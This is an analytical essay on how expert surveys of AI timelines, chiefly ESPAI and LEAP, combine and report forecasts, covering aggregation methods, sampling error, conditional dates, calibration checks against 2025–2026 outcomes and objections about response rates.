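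Several critics of the essay reported in the comments that on the forecasting site Metaculus, both the median and the geometric mean of odds had beaten the ordinary mean on yes-or-no questions. One also built a simulation in which experts see the same evidence unfold but stop watching at different times. The more extreme forecasts tend to come from those who watched longest, so a method that gives them more weight does better. Another commenter gave an example where the mean fails badly. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and one person puts it at 1 in 10, the mean is about 1 in 100.

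The geometric mean of odds is little help for ESPAI because it breaks down on answers of 0% and 100%. A single 0% makes the combined odds zero, a single 100% makes them infinite, and if both are present the result is undefined. Many ESPAI respondents answer 0% or 100%, and many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100% in almost any given year. The method can work on a smaller set of less extreme forecasts. Atkinson fitted gamma curves to some individual forecasts of artificial general intelligence, combined them this way, and got a 50% date of 2043 and results "pretty similar" to the original aggregation.

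An analyst can make the method usable by clipping extreme probabilities, for example by raising those below 1% to 1% and lowering those above 99% to 99%. But then the cutoff largely determines the answer. Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean of the ESPAI curves roughly matches the geometric mean of odds when probabilities are clipped to between about 10% and 90%. He considers that range far too narrow, since the survey asks for 10% and 90% dates.

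### What Adamczewski's version changes

Adamczewski's preferred curve uses flexible distributions and the median. It also pools the HLMI and FAOL answers, treating them as two wordings of one question about when machines could do all human work. More people answered about HLMI, so he resamples the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight. His dates differ a good deal from those that ESPAI's original method gives:

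| Curve (2023 data) | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma fits, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma fits, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, gamma fits, mean (rough estimate) | about 2037 | about 2080 | well after 2110 |
| Both pooled, flexible fits, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL date of 2110 is Adamczewski's figure for the original method, but Grace and colleagues published 2116. Adamczewski gives no dates for pooling without the median, so the estimates in the table come from drawing straight lines between the known points on the HLMI and FAOL curves and averaging the two curves. In 2110, for example, HLMI is at 80% and FAOL at 50%, so the pooled mean is 65%.

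Pooling accounts for nearly all of the move in the 50% date, from 2047 to the 2070s. Adamczewski notes that when he keeps the questions separate, his method gives almost the same 50% years as the original. Using the median mainly narrows the spread of dates. It makes the 20% date about a decade later and the 80% date earlier, at 2103, which is before the 80% date in either of the original curves. Pooling alone couldn't produce an 80% date that early, because the average of two curves always lies between them.

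Adamczewski is moderately confident that pooling is an improvement. He mainly argues that people will quote a single date whatever the authors do, and that when given two they mostly choose the earlier one. He also points out that Grace and colleagues already average over the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms, so anyone who objects to combining different wordings should object to that too. But averaging two ways of asking about the same event is easier to defend than averaging two definitions that respondents may not have taken to mean the same thing. Equal weighting is also a choice, and weighting by the number of respondents instead would give HLMI more than two-thirds of the total and make the pooled 50% date earlier.

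He has high confidence in the flexible distributions, which hardly affect the result, but "very low" confidence in the median, even though the 2103 date depends heavily on it. He calls the mean a reasonable option and says he chose the median only because it gives the same curve in both directions. A survey team could avoid depending on this choice by publishing both curves side by side for each question, which takes little extra work now that Adamczewski's code is public.

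## Reading and checking the published dates

The shaded band around each combined curve in ESPAI's graphs shows sampling error, which is how far the average might have moved if different researchers from the same population had responded. A reader could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion. The band doesn't show how uncertain each respondent was or how much respondents disagreed with one another, and in 2023 both were far larger than the sampling error.

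### Uncertainty, disagreement and sampling error

The analysts get the band by bootstrapping. Many times over, they draw a random sample from the respondents, allowing duplicates, and recompute the average curve. They then shade the middle 95% of the curves. The band is narrow because the survey is large. Probabilities must lie between 0% and 100%, so their standard deviation can't exceed 50 percentage points. With 1,714 people answering about HLMI in 2023, the 95% margin on the average for any year is at most about 2.4 points each way. Around 2047, where the curve reaches 50%, 2.4 points correspond to between one and five years.

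The spread among individual experts is much wider than the bootstrap band. On Adamczewski's pooled curve, the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048, but a quarter of experts gave it less than 1% and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For 2103, the median is 80%, and the middle half of experts ranged from 25% to 100%. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would fill almost the whole plot, so Adamczewski shades only the middle half. Surveying ten times as many people would shrink the bootstrap band by about two-thirds but leave the spread among experts roughly the same.

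Some of the range comes from wording, because the pooled curve mixes answers to different questions. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided. But people who saw the same question also disagreed widely. When the survey asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%.

An analyst can split a combined curve's spread into disagreement between individuals and each individual's own uncertainty. The curve's variance (the square of its standard deviation) equals the average of the individuals' variances plus the variance of their means. Dora and Emil, whose 50% dates were 20 and 100 years away, have means of about 25 and 127 years. That gap accounts for about a third of the variance in their averaged curve, and their own uncertainty for the rest. In LEAP's forecasts, Murphy and colleagues found that uncertainty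 and disagreement each made up about half of the total variation, so much of the spread would remain even if those experts came to agree with one another.

### Comparing one survey with another

ESPAI's combined 50% date for HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 wave to 2047 in the 2023 wave, and its date for FAOL moved from 2164 to 2116. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), reports both changes but describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. This is wrong because the FAOL question includes an instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption. Anyone relying on the review would wrongly think that the 2116 date includes the time employers would take to adopt the machines.

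The two waves asked almost identical questions, so wording can't explain the 13-year shift. The sample might explain some of it. AI Impacts surveyed researchers from two publication venues in 2022 and six in 2023, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. Researchers at the four added venues may already have had different timelines. Recomputing the 2023 curve from the two original venues alone would help separate the effect of the new sample from a real change in opinion. Researchers could plausibly have changed their minds, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in the fourteen months between the waves.

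Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) got a different result in an earlier comparison, *Forecasting AI Progress*, which started from the 2016 ESPAI. In 2019 they surveyed a new cross-section of machine learning researchers and also recontacted all 352 people who had answered in 2016. Of those 352, 84 replied, and the team could match 49 of them to usable forecasts from both years.

| Comparison | Same people? | Same definition? | 50% date |
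|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2019, cross-section | No | No | 2058 to 2060 |
| 2016 to 2019, re-contacted panel | Yes | Yes | 2062 to 2076 |
| 2022 to 2023, ESPAI | No, and more venues | Yes | 2060 to 2047 |

The panel is the cleanest of these comparisons because a change in who responded can't explain its 14-year shift. But its 49 people are only 14% of the original respondents, and the shift wasn't statistically significant, so the panel is weak evidence that researchers' timelines lengthened between 2016 and 2019.

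The cross-section's apparent stability is harder to interpret. Its respondents estimated when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is an easier target than ESPAI's HLMI, which the 2016 respondents had dated, so the 2019 date should have been earlier if opinion hadn't changed. But the cross-section's question also omitted the panel's instruction to assume no major disruption to science, and that omission should make dates later. The two-year difference could therefore be the net result of two larger effects that offset each other. For this reason, AI Impacts considers much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with its own. However, Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the 2016 answers with their own method of combining curves, so a difference in method doesn't explain the gap between the 2058 and 2060 dates.

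Dates for particular tasks can also change even when the HLMI date does not. Researchers surveyed in 2016 put the 50% date for an AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller at 2059, and those surveyed in 2019 put it at 2034.

LEAP regularly surveys the same people. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, its panelists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The mean for superforecasters, who have strong records on other forecasting questions, rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Some individual forecasts changed much more than these averages. Of the participants who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by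 more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

AI Impacts has now published ESPAI's 2024 wave, which surveyed over 1,000 researchers, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). A reader should check its venues and wording in the same way before adding its dates to a trend. Researchers' policy preferences don't belong on a timeline. For example, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development, but someone could want that whether their 50% date was 2030 or 2080.

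### LEAP's 2050 is a conditional date

In its spring 2026 wave, LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two steps. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. They then said when they expected this to happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80% in the first step. In the second, the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

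The dates apply only to the 80% of cases in which the panel agrees before 2100. Reading the medians as one person's forecast, the overall probability for each year is the conditional one multiplied by 0.8:

| | By 2039 | By 2050 | By 2065 | Before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the panel agrees before 2100 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Overall | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

So the overall probability of arrival by 2050 is about 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until about 2057, assuming it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. There is no 90% date before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's heading gives 2050 as the median forecast without mentioning the condition, which makes it look like an ordinary 50% date.

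Even the corrected figures are approximate, because the median for the first part and the medians for the second may come from different people. Analysts could avoid this by multiplying each panelist's two answers before combining the resulting curves.

LEAP's 2050 and ESPAI's 2047 are also dates for different events, so the gap between them doesn't show that timelines lengthened by three years. LEAP's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, and it can cost up to five times as much as human labor. ESPAI's HLMI has to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. LEAP's date is also for when panelists agree that a system meets the definition, which could be some years after one first does. Relying on the panel's agreement gives the question a clear way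 to resolve, but it makes the date depend partly on how quickly panelists change their minds.

### Testing forecasts against events

A 10% date that passes without the event does not refute a forecast, but it should change it. An imaginary forecaster whose dates match Müller and Bostrom's medians gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Once 2022 has passed without HLMI, 90 percentage points of the original forecast remain, and 40 of them fall before 2040. The chance of HLMI by 2040 therefore drops from 50% to 44% (40/90), and the even-odds date moves to about 2044. This calculation leaves out all other news, and there has been a great deal since 2012.

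Checking calibration takes many events. If someone is well calibrated, the things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. If their 10% dates for 20 unrelated milestones have all passed, about two of the milestones should have happened. There is a 12% chance that none would have, so seeing none is weak evidence of overconfidence. There is only about a 4% chance of five or more, which would be better evidence that the dates were too late. Twenty people dating one milestone don't provide 20 tests, because the same event decides all of them. AI milestones aren't unrelated either, since one better model can reach several at once.

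Two years after a survey, a 50% date 30 years away can also look too late, because AI may already have reached the milestone. It can't look too early until the date has passed. Anyone who collects milestones that AI reached ahead of schedule will therefore find dates that were too late, even if the forecasters were well calibrated. A fair test sets the questions and the checking date in advance.

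The 2025 AI forecasting survey did that. As Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, explain, 421 people forecast a set of AI indicators for the end of 2025, answering between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, later compared the median forecasts with the outcomes:

| Indicator | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
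| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

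The forecasts were good for benchmarks, with Cybench the main exception, but much worse for revenue and public concern. OpenAI's announcement of o3 helped some respondents, because it came while the survey was open and raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The starting figure for revenue was also out of date. Even from a corrected $6.4 billion, revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8, while many respondents expected it to double or triple.

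The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. The Brier score, a common way to score such answers, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. These three answers score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, though three events are too few to judge anyone by.

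Half of these respondents expected HLMI by 2030, but their success in predicting benchmark scores gives little support for that date, because respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the scores about as well or slightly better. As Epoch AI points out, two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about how much the scores have to do with HLMI. The definition of HLMI also needs checking. Epoch AI gives the same definition as ESPAI, with physical tasks apparently included, but the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the same group's HLMI as covering only cognitive tasks.

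Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, scored his own forecasts and other people's in October 2026. He found that nearly everyone had underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most panelists did. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

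LEAP's spring 2026 wave had a similar problem. It asked for the length, in human expert time, of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The experts' median answer was 3.4 hours, but the evaluation group METR had already published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed in May. These questions had fixed dates, so selective scoring alone can't explain the pattern. The pattern doesn't extend to economic effects, since most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

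The biggest miss was in mathematics. In ESPAI's December 2024 wave, according to Todd, the median estimate for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. There are seven of these problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each in 2000. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. A 50% date of 2054 allows for an earlier solution, but on a curve shaped like Dora's with that 50% date, the chance of a solution by September 2026 is a little over 1%.

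Other forecasters were less surprised, or at least had considered it more likely. Murphy and colleagues reported a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027, an estimate he calls "woefully off".

Proving theorems is one of the tasks that HLMI must be able to do, so this is some reason to suspect that the older HLMI dates are also too late. It isn't a reason to move them by the same 28 years, because HLMI arrives only when machines can do even the hardest task, and mathematics turned out not to be the hardest.

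### Objections to the surveys

In October 2025, Katja Grace answered common criticisms of ESPAI in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, including one about its response rate. About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited in 2023 took the survey. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but by that analysis a survey sent to as many people as ESPAI would be expected to get around 10%. A comparable survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%.

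A survey with a normal response rate can still give a biased result. Suppose 15% of the people invited respond, and half of them give a 50% date before 2047, but only 40% of the non-respondents would have done so. The share among everyone invited would then be 41.5%. Whether non-respondents think differently therefore matters more than whether the response rate is normal.

Grace gives several reasons to doubt that respondents differ much from non-respondents. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team offered payment and sent many reminders. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page, which means few people quit in protest. The team also looked up the demographics of non-respondents. People who had been undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier, so correcting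 for their underrepresentation would make the published date slightly earlier.

Grace's strongest argument, however, is about risk. Respondents who had given little thought to the social effects of advanced AI gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as the full sample. This makes it unlikely that the figure came from worried researchers being more willing to respond. Checking the HLMI dates for this bias would require the same comparison for those answers. Grace also suggests paying some people much more than the usual $50 to see how much reluctant respondents' answers differ, which would be worth doing for the dates too.

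Grace concedes much of the objection that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting. Respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be fairly inaccurate, and their answers change with the wording of the question. She recommends treating the results as rough estimates. She defends using them because policymakers have to rely on some guess, and many informed guesses are often better than a decision-maker's own unstated one. This is reasonable when the alternative really is an unstated guess. It is less persuasive now that forecasters with track records answer similar questions, although superforecasters' records on AI haven't been good lately either.

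In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, O'Donovan's team at University College London values researchers' answers to such surveys for what they show about current perceptions of risk, not for their predictive power. The team asked over 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?"

Some critics also complain that surveys like ESPAI hide the diversity of opinion among researchers, a complaint Grace's FAQ doesn't directly address. A headline date alone does hide it, but the underlying answers show it, with a range from 1% to 60% for 2048. Printing that range beside the date would address much of the complaint. Numbers can't show why people disagree, or whether they think the question is worth asking. ESPAI already asks a random subset of respondents open follow-up questions, and could publish a selection of those answers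 alongside the dates.
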